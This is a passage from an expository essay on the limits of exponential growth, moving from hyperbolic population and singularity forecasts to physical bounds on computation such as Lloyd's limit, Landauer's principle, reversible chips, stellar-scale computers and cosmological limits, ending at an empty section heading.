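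This simple version also reaches infinity. Kremer's fuller version does not have to, because it drops the assumption that population adjusts instantly. As technology speeds up, births can no longer keep pace and income per person rises. Extra income speeds up population growth at low incomes but slows it at high incomes, partly because parents' time becomes more valuable and partly because people are better educated. Population growth therefore peaks and then declines. Kremer knew in 1993 that growth had already slowed, and he took the slowing effect of high incomes from other research, so his model explains the slowdown but did not predict it.

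### Scarcity or falling birth rates

If scarcity had stopped the population explosion, death rates should have risen and incomes fallen, but neither happened. According to Origo, mortality usually fell first, families then had fewer children, and contraception and the move to cities reinforced the change. IBTimes UK reports that the global birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level. That is about the cut the peoplo-stat was supposed to make, and it happened without a world authority imposing it. Kremer's explanation does involve one kind of scarcity, parents' limited time, but this is very different from running out of food or land.

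The population case is therefore weak evidence that growth continues until the material runs out. It also doesn't show that growth in computing will slow for similar reasons, because the tendency of people to have fewer children as they get richer has no equivalent in chip production.

Alexander (2019) argues in the blog post *1960* that slower population growth "cancelled" a technological singularity, and that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. The audio version (SSC Podcast, 2019) labels the argument very speculative, but Kremer's numbers make it more concrete. In his general research equation, technology improves at a rate proportional to $p^{\psi}A^{\phi}$. By combining modern growth rates with the historical record, he estimates φ at 0.4 and ψ at 1.2. With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on technology is only 0.4, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially.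 If the number of researchers rose in proportion to technology, the exponent would be 1.6, and the model would again reach infinity in a finite time.

### A singularity as a turning point

Johansen and Sornette refitted the population curve with data up to 1998, also analysed world output and stock indices, and put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. The date depends heavily on the equation used. A hyperbola with a free exponent gave 2078. Adding oscillations that get faster towards the end gave 2056, with a second-best fit at 2079. They then tested how far the date moved when they dropped early or late data points. Seven of the eight versions roughly agreed, and the exception was the one whose data ended in 1970.

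Von Foerster's range of 2021 to 2032 does not overlap with Johansen and Sornette's range of 2042 to 2062. The two forecasts use different equations, but slowing population growth would also push the fitted singularity later. A fitted date that moves later as new data come in suggests that the quantity is departing from the curve. The older data are also less informative than they look because, as Johansen and Sornette point out, historians of population produced them with statistical models.

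Both authors regard a fitted singularity as the sign of an approaching change of regime, and neither expected an infinite population. They illustrate this with a coin spinning to rest on a table. In the ideal equations the coin makes infinitely many turns in a finite time, but a real coin goes round faster and faster until friction abruptly stops it. On this view, the transition began when population growth peaked around 1970, about 80 years before their date. That gap is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied.

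Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales (2011), in *The singularity as a phase transition*, apply the same reading to information technology. They examined six long records of storage, bandwidth and computing speed. In all six, they could reject exponential growth but not growth with shrinking doubling times. They expect these trends to break before they reach infinity, perhaps at physical limits or sooner because of the rising cost of chip factories.

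On this reading, the trend must end by the date of the fitted singularity, but that date doesn't indicate the level at which growth will stop or what will follow. Johansen and Sornette's scenarios include ecological collapse, a society that values knowledge over material wealth, and the settlement of other planets with another singularity centuries later. Their forecast is also hard to falsify, because they take acceleration as evidence of the singularity and deceleration as evidence that the transition has begun.

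### Counting milestones

Other forecasters count turning points in history. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, compiled 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet, and Kurzweil used them as evidence for an approaching singularity. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same list. He assumes that all the milestones are equally important, and that importance is the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The added complexity is then

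$$\Delta C_i = \frac{I}{\Delta T_i}$$

where *I* is the same for every milestone and Δ*T*ᵢ is the gap before the next. In other words, he measures complexity entirely by how close together the milestones are.

Modis plotted this against milestone number instead of year. In the exponential fit, each gap between milestones is slightly less than half as long as the last, so the gaps add up to a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's series. This fit put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinitely many by about 2022 if the curve continued. A logistic fit put the next two in 2033 and 2078. Both curves matched the past about equally well, except that the exponential overshot the latest point. Modis saw none of the five milestones arrive and concluded that change was at its peak and would soon slow.

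His own forecast also missed, by ten years. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone, ten years earlier than he had forecast, and expects the next one around 2050 to 2052. The exponential forecast was much further off, but his data do not yet show a slowdown. From the Renaissance onwards, the gaps between milestones in the older list are 316, 123, 50 and 45 years, and AI adds one of 28, so each gap is shorter than the one before. Modis acknowledges that the decline in complexity he predicts follows directly from his choice of a logistic curve.

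The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a separate list, from the origin of life to the information revolution. The social scientist Andrey Korotayev fitted hyperbolas to both lists and found singularities near 2027 for Panov's and 2029 for the one Kurzweil used. Korotayev noted that both dates are close to von Foerster's and interpreted them as an inflection point after which global development slows. The list Kurzweil used therefore gives a singularity around 2022, one around 2029 or none, depending on the curve fitted to it.

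The choice of milestones is an even bigger problem. People remember recent events better than old ones, and Modis recalls someone telling him that Facebook was as important as the internet. If memory explained the whole pattern, a singularity would seem close to observers in any century. Modis replies that people do remember the very greatest events, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six most recent milestones, all since the Renaissance. This is a fair answer about forgetting, but it means that a forecast for the whole of civilisation depends mainly on six points and the assumption that they matter equally.

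His method may also create some of the acceleration. For the 2025 paper he collected 128 events, including 25 that ChatGPT supplied and he checked, and grouped them into time bins that get geometrically wider further back in time. These bins can separate two twentieth-century events but not two Stone Age events the same number of years apart.

### Inferring a ceiling from a trend

Early data can rule out some curves, such as a plain logistic, which never fitted the long record because population growth rates rose for thousands of years. A hyperbola with a ceiling is much harder to rule out, because it looks like an ordinary hyperbola until the ceiling is fairly close. In the 1960s, just before the break, population grew faster than the hyperbola required, which suggested that no ceiling was near.

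A break takes time to recognise. Kremer had data up to 1990, two decades or more after growth peaked. He found little evidence of a break at 1970 when he weighted the data to allow for periods of unequal length, though he found one at 1960 without the weights. He believed in the break mainly because he had an economic explanation for it.

Population growth has slowed, but how large the population will get is still uncertain. Modis fits a logistic curve to world population since 1950. The curve rises fastest in 1997, when there were a little under six billion people. A logistic curve rises fastest at half its final level, so this implies a ceiling of nearly 12 billion. The United Nations projects a peak of 10.3 billion followed by a decline, which a logistic curve cannot represent.

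## Lloyd's limit on what a kilogram of matter can compute

Physics gives an upper bound on computation, which a fit to past growth cannot do. Hutter put no number on computronium, his best possible computer, but Seth Lloyd, a mechanical engineer and physicist at MIT, calculated one in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). He worked out the performance of an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, using only the basic constants of physics and making no assumption about how anyone would build it.

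### From energy to speed

When a bit flips from 0 to 1, the computer moves between two states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty. In quantum mechanics, such states have zero overlap. Margolus and Levitin proved a limit on how quickly a system can get from one such state to another in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998).

Count energy from the lowest level the system can have, and let the system start as a mixture of states with energies $E_n$, each with a share of $|c_n|^2$. Its overlap with its own starting state at time *t* is then

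$$S(t) = \sum_n |c_n|^2\, e^{-iE_n t/\hbar}$$

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Each term turns like a clock hand, at a speed proportional to its energy, and the overlap reaches zero when the hands cancel out. The proof relies on the inequality cos *x* ≥ 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*), which holds for every *x* from zero upwards. Applied to each term, it gives

$$\mathrm{Re}\,S(t) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2E\,t}{\pi\hbar} + \frac{2}{\pi}\,\mathrm{Im}\,S(t)$$

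where *E* is the average energy. When the overlap is zero, so are its real and imaginary parts. That leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2*Et*/πħ, and therefore

$$t \;\ge\; \frac{\pi\hbar}{2E}$$

A system with average energy *E* can flip at most 2*E*/πħ times a second, or about 6 × 10^33 times a second per joule. A system in an equal mixture of energy zero and energy 2*E* reaches this rate by alternating between two states. A system that runs through a long sequence of different states can go only half as fast, so Margolus and Levitin quote 3 × 10^33 operations a second per joule.

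Lloyd took the faster rate and gave the computer all the energy in its mass. For one kilogram, *E* = *mc*² is 8.99 × 10^16 joules, so

$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar} = \frac{2 \times 8.99\times10^{16}}{\pi \times 1.05\times10^{-34}} \approx 5.4\times10^{50}\ \text{operations per second}$$

The machine's design does not affect this total. If *N* logic gates share the energy equally, each one runs *N* times slower than a single gate with all of it. The total is proportional to mass, as in Hutter's definition.

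The theorem itself is secure, and *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review, lists several later proofs. Using it as a limit on computing also requires assuming that every logical operation moves the whole computer into a state fully distinguishable from the one before. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) gives a counterexample. The clock built into this quantum computer is in a broad wave spread over a great many steps of the program at once. As the wave moves along, the machine passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however many operations the program contains. The number of operations per unit of time and energy therefore grows in proportion to the length of the program, without limit.

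With interactions of fixed strength, Jordan's machine gets more speed per joule, but its speed is still limited. Jordan also leaves open whether it could tolerate noise. He thinks a limit applies if bit density and signal speed both have a maximum, because even neighbouring bits then need some minimum time to interact. Lloyd's 5 × 10^50 is therefore a good estimate under a natural assumption, but it does not follow from energy alone. Gambini, Porto and Pullin argue in *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* that gravity lowers the limit by three orders of magnitude for parallel computation and nine for serial computation.

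### Memory in a litre

A system with *N* distinguishable states can store log₂ *N* bits. Entropy measures the number of states on a logarithmic scale, so the maximum memory is *S*/(*k* ln 2), where *S* is now the highest entropy that a kilogram of energy can have in a litre and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. An exact value would require a complete theory of particles and gravity, which nobody has. Lloyd estimated it by treating the whole kilogram as light in thermal equilibrium, much as cosmologists treat the early universe. For light at temperature *T* in a volume *V*,

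$$E = \frac{\pi^2\,V\,(kT)^4}{15\,\hbar^3c^3} \qquad\text{and}\qquad S = \frac{4E}{3T}$$

The first equation gives a temperature of 587 million kelvin and the second an entropy of 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin. Dividing the entropy by *k* ln 2 gives 2.13 × 10^31 bits. Including other kinds of particle would raise this only slightly, since even 10,000 times as many kinds would give just ten times the memory.

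Memory depends on volume, unlike speed. The same kilogram spread over 10,000 litres would hold ten times as many bits but perform the same number of operations per second.

In the one-litre version, each bit can flip about 10^19 times a second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross ten centimetres, and in that time every bit flips roughly ten billion times. The machine would therefore work like a vast number of small processors that rarely communicate. It would be excellent for problems that split into independent parts, but much less effective for long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the last.

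### A computer at 600 million degrees

To use all of its memory, the ultimate laptop has to turn all of its matter into energy. Lloyd wrote that its memory would look "like a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang". The energy equals that of about 21 million tons of TNT, and the radiation would press outwards with about 300 trillion times atmospheric pressure, which no container could hold.

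Control is just as difficult. The contents look like random heat to an outside observer, but the computation requires every particle to be in exactly the right state and isolated from everything the operator does not control. All designs for quantum computers work at low energies because this makes precise control possible.

Even a nearly perfect machine would make some errors, and correcting them produces heat. The computer has to send the random information from each error out through its surface. Lloyd calculated how many bits a one-litre computer could radiate at its own temperature and found that it would overheat unless fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong. At that error rate it would still take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output, and would replace its entire energy content in less than a nanosecond. Lloyd rounds the surface down to a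 hundredth of a square metre for the error rate, but his power figure matches the 0.06 square metres of a one-litre cube. He concluded that such a computer would have to run below its maximum speed.

Lloyd also considered a kilogram that remains ordinary matter. It contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, each of which could store one bit, and the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons allow about 10^15 operations per bit per second. This gives 10^40 operations a second, between ten and eleven OOMs below the ultimate laptop. Reading 10^23 bits one after another at 10^12 bits a second would take more than 3,000 years (Lloyd rounds this to 10,000), so the computer would need an enormous number of parallel connections to get data in and out.

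Lloyd warned that there was no guarantee anyone would ever reach the limits, and he left open whether computation is possible at all under the most extreme conditions. Frank's *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* describes the laptop as a hypothetical limiting scenario. The scenario is useful because no arrangement of a kilogram of matter should do better if Lloyd's assumptions hold. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd later applied the same reasoning to the whole universe and arrived at about 10^120 operations so far.

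### Bremermann's limit and the Bekenstein bound

The mathematician Hans Bremermann reached nearly the same speed much earlier by a weaker argument. Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, conjectured that there is a maximum rate of data processing for all systems, artificial or biological. The usual figure, given in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Bremermann's Limit*, is 2 × 10^47 bits a second per gram, or 2 × 10^50 per kilogram. Bremermann (1967), in *Quantum noise and information*, based a later version on the fact that a quantum of a signal with frequency ν has energy *h*ν, where *h* is Planck's constant. That energy cannot exceed the system's total energy, so ν can be at most *mc*²/*h*, which is 1.4 × 10^50 a second for a kilogram.

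Lloyd's formula is exactly four times *mc*²/*h*, so the two limits are close in size. Bremermann's argument concerns sending bits along a channel, whereas Margolus and Levitin's theorem concerns the time that any physical system needs to change state. Lloyd reports that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle, which does not set a minimum time for measuring energy precisely.

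The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits memory and does not mention speed. It states that a region of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most

$$I \le \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this comes to 1.6 × 10^42 bits, about eleven orders of magnitude more than Lloyd's figure for the same mass and volume. The bound is so loose because it allows for any physics, while Lloyd calculated the entropy of a particular kind of content. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* shows how loose the bound is by applying it to a single carbon atom, which could in theory hold about 10^8 bits.

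Only black holes reach the bound. A kilogram compressed into one would have a radius of 1.5 × 10^−27 metres and store 3.8 × 10^16 bits, far fewer than the ultimate laptop, because the radius in the formula is so small. It would still perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second, and signals could travel around it in about the time a bit takes to flip, so it would be a serial computer. It would evaporate in about 10^−19 seconds, after at most about 10^32 operations. Lloyd adds that whether anyone could program a black hole and read the answer depends on a theory of quantum gravity that does not exist yet.

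### The cost of erasing a bit

All these limits concern how much a given amount of matter and energy can do. The Landauer limit concerns the energy that a computer turns into heat.

Suppose that a computer resets a bit to 0 whatever its value was before. Two possible states of the bit become one. The laws of physics are reversible at the smallest scale, so two different states of the whole world cannot turn into the same state. The lost distinction between 0 and 1 must survive somewhere in the surroundings, usually in the random motion of molecules. This doubles the number of states the surroundings can be in and raises their entropy by *k* ln 2. At temperature *T*, that much entropy corresponds to heat of

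$$E_{\min} = kT\ln 2 = 1.38\times10^{-23} \times 300 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

at a room temperature of 300 kelvin. Rolf Landauer of IBM published the argument in 1961. A colder chip would erase bits more cheaply, but a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved to pump the heat back up to room temperature.

Some philosophers of physics have disputed Landauer's principle, and Bennett (2011) answers several of them in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*. One objection is that a computer running a fixed program is in only one state at each step, so no two states really merge. Bennett replies that the hardware still performs an operation that could have merged two states, and that at some moment a part that was confined to one position gains access to twice as much room without doing any work. This wastes energy,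 as when a gas leaks into an empty chamber. *On Landauer's principle and bound for infinite systems* (2017) reports that experiments have confirmed the principle's predictions.

This limit is much more severe than Lloyd's speed limit. If each of the 10^40 operations a second in a kilogram of ordinary matter erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than 150 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. For it to give off only three kilowatts, no more than one operation in 10^16 could erase a bit. Any computer close to Lloyd's limits would therefore have to compute almost entirely without erasing bits.

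### Computing without erasing

Computers can avoid erasing information. An ordinary AND gate erases it by taking two bits and returning one, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. A Toffoli gate takes three bits and returns three. It leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores the original bits.

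Such steps can carry out any deterministic computation, provided the computer keeps a copy of the input. The computer runs the program forwards while saving intermediate results, copies the answer, and then runs the program backwards to undo the intermediate results rather than erase them. The Landauer limit does not apply to this method, called reversible computing, but reversible computers are slower and need more error correction and more parts.

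The speed cost comes from the way chips store bits as electric charge. A conventional chip connects a wire abruptly to the power supply and later drains it, which turns the energy of the charge into heat. Reversible chips use adiabatic switching, in which the supply voltage rises and falls gradually and most of the energy returns to the supply. For a wire with resistance *R* and capacitance *C*, charged to voltage *V* over a time *t* much longer than *RC*, the loss is roughly

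$$E_{\text{loss}} \approx \frac{RC}{t}\,CV^2$$

Taking ten times as long cuts the energy loss to a tenth. *RENESIS* (2026) likewise describes adiabatic operation as trading speed for energy roughly one for one. Bennett points out more generally that in machines exposed to ordinary heat and noise, the loss per step approaches zero only as the speed also approaches zero. Frictionless designs based on colliding balls lose no energy at constant speed, but they must be isolated from all noise.

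Reversible computers still have to erase information when they correct errors. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, point out that correction needs a steady supply of blank bits and that the computer has to discard the random bits that result. If each operation goes wrong with a small probability ε, correction takes at least about *kT* ε ln(1/ε) of energy per operation. At an error rate of one in a million, that is about a 50,000th of the Landauer limit, but the total still grows in proportion to the length of the computation, however good the hardware is.

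Reversible circuits also take up more room, because they need parts for the extra inputs, the leftover outputs and the steps that undo them. *RENESIS* weighs this overhead against the energy saved for each circuit. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes how to convert conventional chip designs and predicts that the chip area will increase. In theory, though, memory grows only by a constant factor with a method that reuses the extra bits, which Reilly and Lloyd credit to Bennett.

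### Reversible chips in 2025 and 2026

Vaire Computing, a London start-up, has gone furthest commercially. In May 2025 it announced that early tests of its components suggested it could halve the electricity needed for many computations, though Kahn (2025) noted in *Fortune* that nobody had independently verified this. In August 2025 the company tested a chip named Ice River, which used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* in Science News. Michael Frank, who built reversible test systems at MIT in the 1990s and now works at Vaire, says Ice River is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recycles energy.

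Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, a circuit that adds numbers. If each factor is the energy used without recovery divided by the energy used with it, the adder saved 29%, which agrees with the 30% figure, and the capacitors, which don't compute anything, saved 44%. The chip ran at 500 megahertz and used a 22-nanometre manufacturing process, which is many years behind the most advanced one.

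An adder is also much simpler than an AI chip. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of Vaire, told eeNews Europe that the logic on the first chip was deliberately simple because most of the effort went into the power supply. The second chip is supposed to compete with conventional designs on power, performance and area. Outside engineers quoted by Science News were impressed but cautious. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream because it is slow. Packing the cooler chips more densely would compensate for the slowness but cost more.

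Vaire promises a path to production chips this decade in its AI Infra Summit profile, *Vaire Computing*, and states on its website that all computation will be reversible in 15 years. A 30% saving on a simple circuit is weak evidence for either claim, but it does show that energy recovery can save more energy than its overhead uses on a real chip, which had been in doubt.

Design software has been another obstacle, since engineers have decades of tools for conventional logic but few for reversible logic. *RENESIS*, a program from August 2026, converts a conventional circuit into a reversible one in any of eight styles, choosing at each stage the version that uses the least energy.

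### An AI chip against the limits

A data-centre AI chip might perform 10^15 arithmetic operations a second on 1,000 watts, hold 10^12 bits in memory and have a mass of one kilogram with its packaging. These round numbers are roughly right for an Nvidia B200, except for the mass, which is a guess. Lloyd counted elementary logic operations, and a 16-bit multiplication takes something like a thousand of them, so the chip performs about 10^18 logic operations a second, using about 10^−15 joules for each.

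| Limit | Value | AI chip | Gap in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of 1 kg, all mass used as energy | 5 × 10^50 operations/s | 10^18 | 33 |
| Bremermann's limit for 1 kg | 2 × 10^50 bits/s | 10^18 | 32 |
| Speed of 1 kg of ordinary matter | 10^40 operations/s | 10^18 | 22 |
| Bekenstein bound, 1 kg in a litre | 2 × 10^42 bits | 10^12 | 30 |
| Memory of 1 kg as radiation in a litre | 2 × 10^31 bits | 10^12 | 19 |
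| Memory of 1 kg at one bit per nucleus | 10^25 bits | 10^12 | 13 |
| Landauer limit at 300 K | 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit | 10^−15 | 5.5 |

If any of the chip's figures were off by a factor of ten, a row would move by one OOM and the pattern would remain. With a doubling every two years, the chip's successors would take about 217 years to reach Lloyd's speed limit. They would reach the limit for ordinary matter after about 146 years. Lloyd thought it highly unlikely that Moore's Law would last that long.

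The Landauer limit is the relevant one for engineering because it is by far the closest and concerns heat, which chip designers already struggle with. Sandia, an American national laboratory, studies reversible computing because thermal limits are approaching, according to Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*. Forethought, a research organisation, uses the Landauer limit to estimate how much growth is left.

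Today's chips have not reached this limit. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a modern transistor loses about 10^−16 joules per operation, 4.5 OOMs above the limit. The rest of the gap in the table comes from wiring, memory and everything else on the chip. Conventional designs probably won't close the gap completely, because a switch operating at energies near *kT* would flip at random. For comparison, Ice River's 30% saving is 0.15 OOMs.

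As long as computers erase bits, more matter does not help once energy is scarce. At room temperature, a thousand watts allows at most 3.5 × 10^23 erasures a second, whether on one chip or a million. With reversible computing, if the energy lost per operation falls in proportion to speed, a thousand times as many devices, each running a thousand times slower, can do the same work with a thousandth of the power. The supply of material would then matter much more, since anyone short of energy could compensate by building more computers.

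## Computers built from planets, stars and galaxies

A computer much larger than Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop has more matter to compute with, but signals take longer to cross it, heat from the middle has further to travel, and at some size its own gravity crushes it. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999) works out how these problems trade off in computers the size of a planet or larger, often called Jupiter brains.

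### A planet made of diamond

Sandberg measures delay by the number of clock cycles that pass while a signal crosses the machine:

$$S = \frac{\text{length}}{\text{signal speed} \times \text{cycle time}}$$

For a human brain, *S* is about 1. If the components get faster, *S* rises unless the machine shrinks, so a fast computer should be small and dense. Unfortunately, small and dense computers are hard to cool. The heat that a sphere produces grows with its volume, while the surface that radiates the heat grows only with the square of its radius. If each cubic metre gives off *P* watts and the parts tolerate a temperature *T*, the largest possible radius is

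$$r_{\max} = \frac{3\sigma T^4}{P}$$

where σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiated heat. At 1,000 kelvin and one watt per cubic metre, the limit is 170 km, the size of a large asteroid. Gravity allows much more. By Sandberg's estimate, a solid diamond sphere collapses at a radius of about 9,760 km. Halving the density doubles this radius and allows four times the mass, but it also doubles the delays.

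His design "Zeus" is a diamond sphere with a radius of 9,000 km and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its processing nodes are 0.3 millimetres wide and switch every picosecond, so light can cross a node in one cycle. Each node has 100 connections, one of which is long-distance. The nodes form a layer only 1,350 metres thick at the surface. The long-distance connections take up about 2,200 times as much volume, so more than 99.9% of the planet is wiring.

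Sandberg says Zeus could perform up to 10^49 operations a second, but this doesn't fit the dimensions he gives. The layer has room for about 5 × 10^28 nodes, a billion times fewer than he states, which gives 5 × 10^40 operations a second if each node is a single processor. He expects each node to contain many processors, which might raise the total by up to 12 orders of magnitude. Even then, Zeus would be 12 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's limit for that much ordinary matter.

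Cooling limits Zeus much more severely. Sandberg keeps it at 4 kelvin in a universe at 3 kelvin, where it can radiate only 10^10 watts, or about three watts per thousand cubic kilometres. That allows 2.6 × 10^32 bit erasures a second, so at most one operation in 200 million can erase a bit. A warmer planet could erase more, because radiated power grows as the fourth power of temperature, while the energy needed for each erasure grows only in proportion to temperature. At 300 kelvin it could manage 600,000 times as many erasures, but it would need almost three times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. Warming the planet therefore shifts the limit from cooling to energy supply. At either temperature, a signal takes 0.03 seconds to travel from the centre to the surface, during which each node goes through 30 billion cycles.

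### Shells around a star

A star is the obvious source of more energy. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with solar collectors. Sandberg's second design, "Uranos", is a swarm of collectors and computers at the Earth's distance from the Sun, with a temperature of about 395 kelvin. If it turned 30% of the Sun's output into useful work, it could erase about 3 × 10^46 bits a second, roughly 10^14 times as many as Zeus. Sandberg's printed figure is a quarter of this because he uses less power than 30% of the Sun's output. Signals between distant parts would take 11 minutes on average.

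Uranos radiates waste heat at 395 kelvin, which a colder machine could still use. Robert Bradbury proposed nesting several shells of computers around a star, an arrangement he called a Matrioshka brain after the Russian dolls. The innermost shell runs on starlight, and each of the others runs on the waste heat of the shell inside it.

Nesting helps less than one might expect. In a steady state, the star's whole power *L* passes through every shell. If each shell is an ideal heat engine and shell *i* has temperature $T_i$, it can erase at most

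$$\frac{L}{k\ln 2}\left(\frac{1}{T_i}-\frac{1}{T_{i-1}}\right)$$

bits a second. When these terms are added up, the intermediate temperatures cancel, leaving only the star's temperature and that of the outermost shell. One ideal shell at the outermost temperature could erase just as many bits. The inner shells may still be worth building, since each has to cope with only part of the temperature range, but they do not raise the ceiling.

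Increasing the number of erasures requires a colder, and therefore larger, outermost shell. Halving the shell's temperature requires four times the radius and 16 times the area, and at best roughly doubles the number of erasures. The table assumes that the outermost shell uses all the solar system's matter outside the Sun except hydrogen and helium, which Sandberg puts at 1.7 × 10^26 kg.

| Outer temperature | Radius (Earth-Sun distances) | Matter per square metre | Average signal delay | Maximum erasures per second |
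|---|---|---|---|---|
| 395 K | 1 | 600 kg | 11 minutes | 9 × 10^46 |
| 200 K | 3.9 | 40 kg | 43 minutes | 2 × 10^47 |
| 100 K | 16 | 2.5 kg | 2.9 hours | 4 × 10^47 |
| 50 K | 62 | 0.15 kg | 11.5 hours | 8 × 10^47 |

The last row has nearly 4,000 times the area of the first but only about eight times the erasures. Sandberg also calculated that a shell extracting work from the difference between its own temperature and that of space would work best at 6 kelvin, 26 light-days from the Sun. At that distance, the same matter would form a layer about 30 nanometres thick. He dismissed this shell as far too large because of the material it would need and the communication delays. As a shell gets larger and colder, the main limit shifts from energy to the supply of atoms. Mining the Sun would provide more atoms, but the shell would still have only one star's power.

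### Growth at the speed of light

Beyond one star, matter is plentiful but far away. The amount of matter inside a sphere expanding at the speed of light grows only as *t*³, where *t* is the sphere's age, so each doubling takes about 26% of the sphere's age when that doubling starts. If computing doubles every 18 months, the growth in matter falls behind after about six years, not long after the first machines reach the nearest star.

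Slower exponentials take longer to reach this limit. Sandberg's blog page *Energetics of the brain and AI* extrapolates world energy use, which doubles about every 45 years. At that rate, it would equal the total sunlight falling on the Earth in about 300 years and the Sun's whole output in 911 years. The Sun's neighbourhood has roughly one star for every 250 cubic light years. If expansion at the speed of light began only when demand matched the Sun's output, demand would exceed the output of all the stars within reach about 1,100 years later, even if every star were as bright as the Sun. Most of the galaxy's stars would still be too far away to have been reached.

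Storage can grow slightly faster than matter. The Bekenstein bound is proportional to mass times radius, so the most information the sphere could hold grows as *t*⁴. This is still a fixed power of time, so any growing exponential eventually overtakes it.

Cubic growth ends too, because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) estimate that a civilisation could reach 6 × 10^50 kg of matter if it expanded at half the speed of light, and 2 × 10^52 kg at 99% of the speed of light. About 85% of this is dark matter, which may be useless for building anything. Stars make up less than 1% of the total, and planets and other condensed matter about 0.001%.

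### Six hundred years of Moore's Law

In 2004 the physicists Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculated how much information anyone could ever process in a universe whose expansion is accelerating. They assumed that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, stays constant. Space then expands exponentially at a rate *H*, and anything further away than *c*/*H* recedes faster than light.

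They imagined self-replicating machines spreading out at almost the speed of light, turning all the matter they meet into radiation and beaming it home. Machines that travel more than half the distance to the horizon can never send a signal back, so only an eighth of the volume is useful. The expansion of the universe stretches the returning radiation and reduces its energy by another factor of eight on average. That leaves a 64th of the energy inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. This figure treats the expansion as purely exponential, and allowing for the effect of matter on today's expansion would roughly double it.

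The horizon also gives off faint radiation, with a temperature of

$$T = \frac{\hbar H}{2\pi k}$$

which is a little under 3 × 10^−30 kelvin. A computer can't get colder than this without spending energy on refrigeration. Dividing the energy by the Landauer limit at this temperature gives

$$\frac{E}{kT\ln 2} \approx 1.35\times10^{120}\ \text{bits}$$

Going from one bit to 1.35 × 10^120 bits takes about 399 doublings (log₂(1.35 × 10^120)). At 18 months each, these take 599 years, so Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's Law cannot continue for more than 600 years.

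Six hundred years is a very generous limit, because collecting the energy would take billions of years. In 600 years, machines moving at the speed of light could reach only about 3.6 million stars. Even if all the matter in those stars computed at Lloyd's limit for the entire period, it would perform fewer than 10^98 operations. Counting from one as before, an 18-month doubling would therefore have to stop more than a century before Krauss and Starkman's date, because the speed of light would keep nearly all of the 10^67 joules out of reach.

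The machines could also compute where they are and send back only the results. This avoids losing energy on the way home, but each machine has to finish before it loses contact. Krauss and Starkman found that this method yields about a sixth as much computation as bringing everything home, if each operation processes one bit. Signal delay limits this method, whereas energy and the minimum temperature limit the other.

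### Operations so far and bits to come

Lloyd's 2002 estimate is also about 10^120, but it is for the number of operations that the universe could have performed since the Big Bang. He multiplied the energy of all the matter within the horizon by the age of the universe and applied the same speed limit as for his laptop. To estimate the universe's memory, he imagined turning all the matter into radiation, which gives 10^90 bits. On average, each bit could have flipped 10^30 times.

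| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd | operations | Big Bang to now | 10^120 |
| Lloyd | bits stored in matter and energy | now | 10^90 |
| Lloyd | bits stored, including gravity | now | 10^120 |
| Krauss and Starkman | bits processed in one place | all of the future | 1.35 × 10^120 |

The two processing estimates agree because both are roughly *c*⁵/(ℏ*GH*²), where *G* is the gravitational constant. Lloyd uses the age of the universe where Krauss and Starkman use 1/*H*, and the two happen to be close at present. Krauss and Starkman's figure assumes that processing each bit requires at least the energy given by the Landauer limit. A reversible computer could perform more operations than their figure allows, but it would still have to use at least that much energy whenever it corrected an error.

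Lloyd estimated that all human-made computers had performed no more than 10^31 operations in the two years before his estimate. Starting from that figure instead of a single bit leaves 89 orders of magnitude of growth, or 296 doublings, which would take about 440 years at 18 months each.

*A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) gives a looser bound based on waste. A civilisation inside one horizon cannot dispose of more entropy than the horizon can hold, about 4 × 10^122 bits. That is 300 times Krauss and Starkman's figure, but with a doubling every 18 months, reaching it would take only 12 years longer.

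### Endless thought on finite energy

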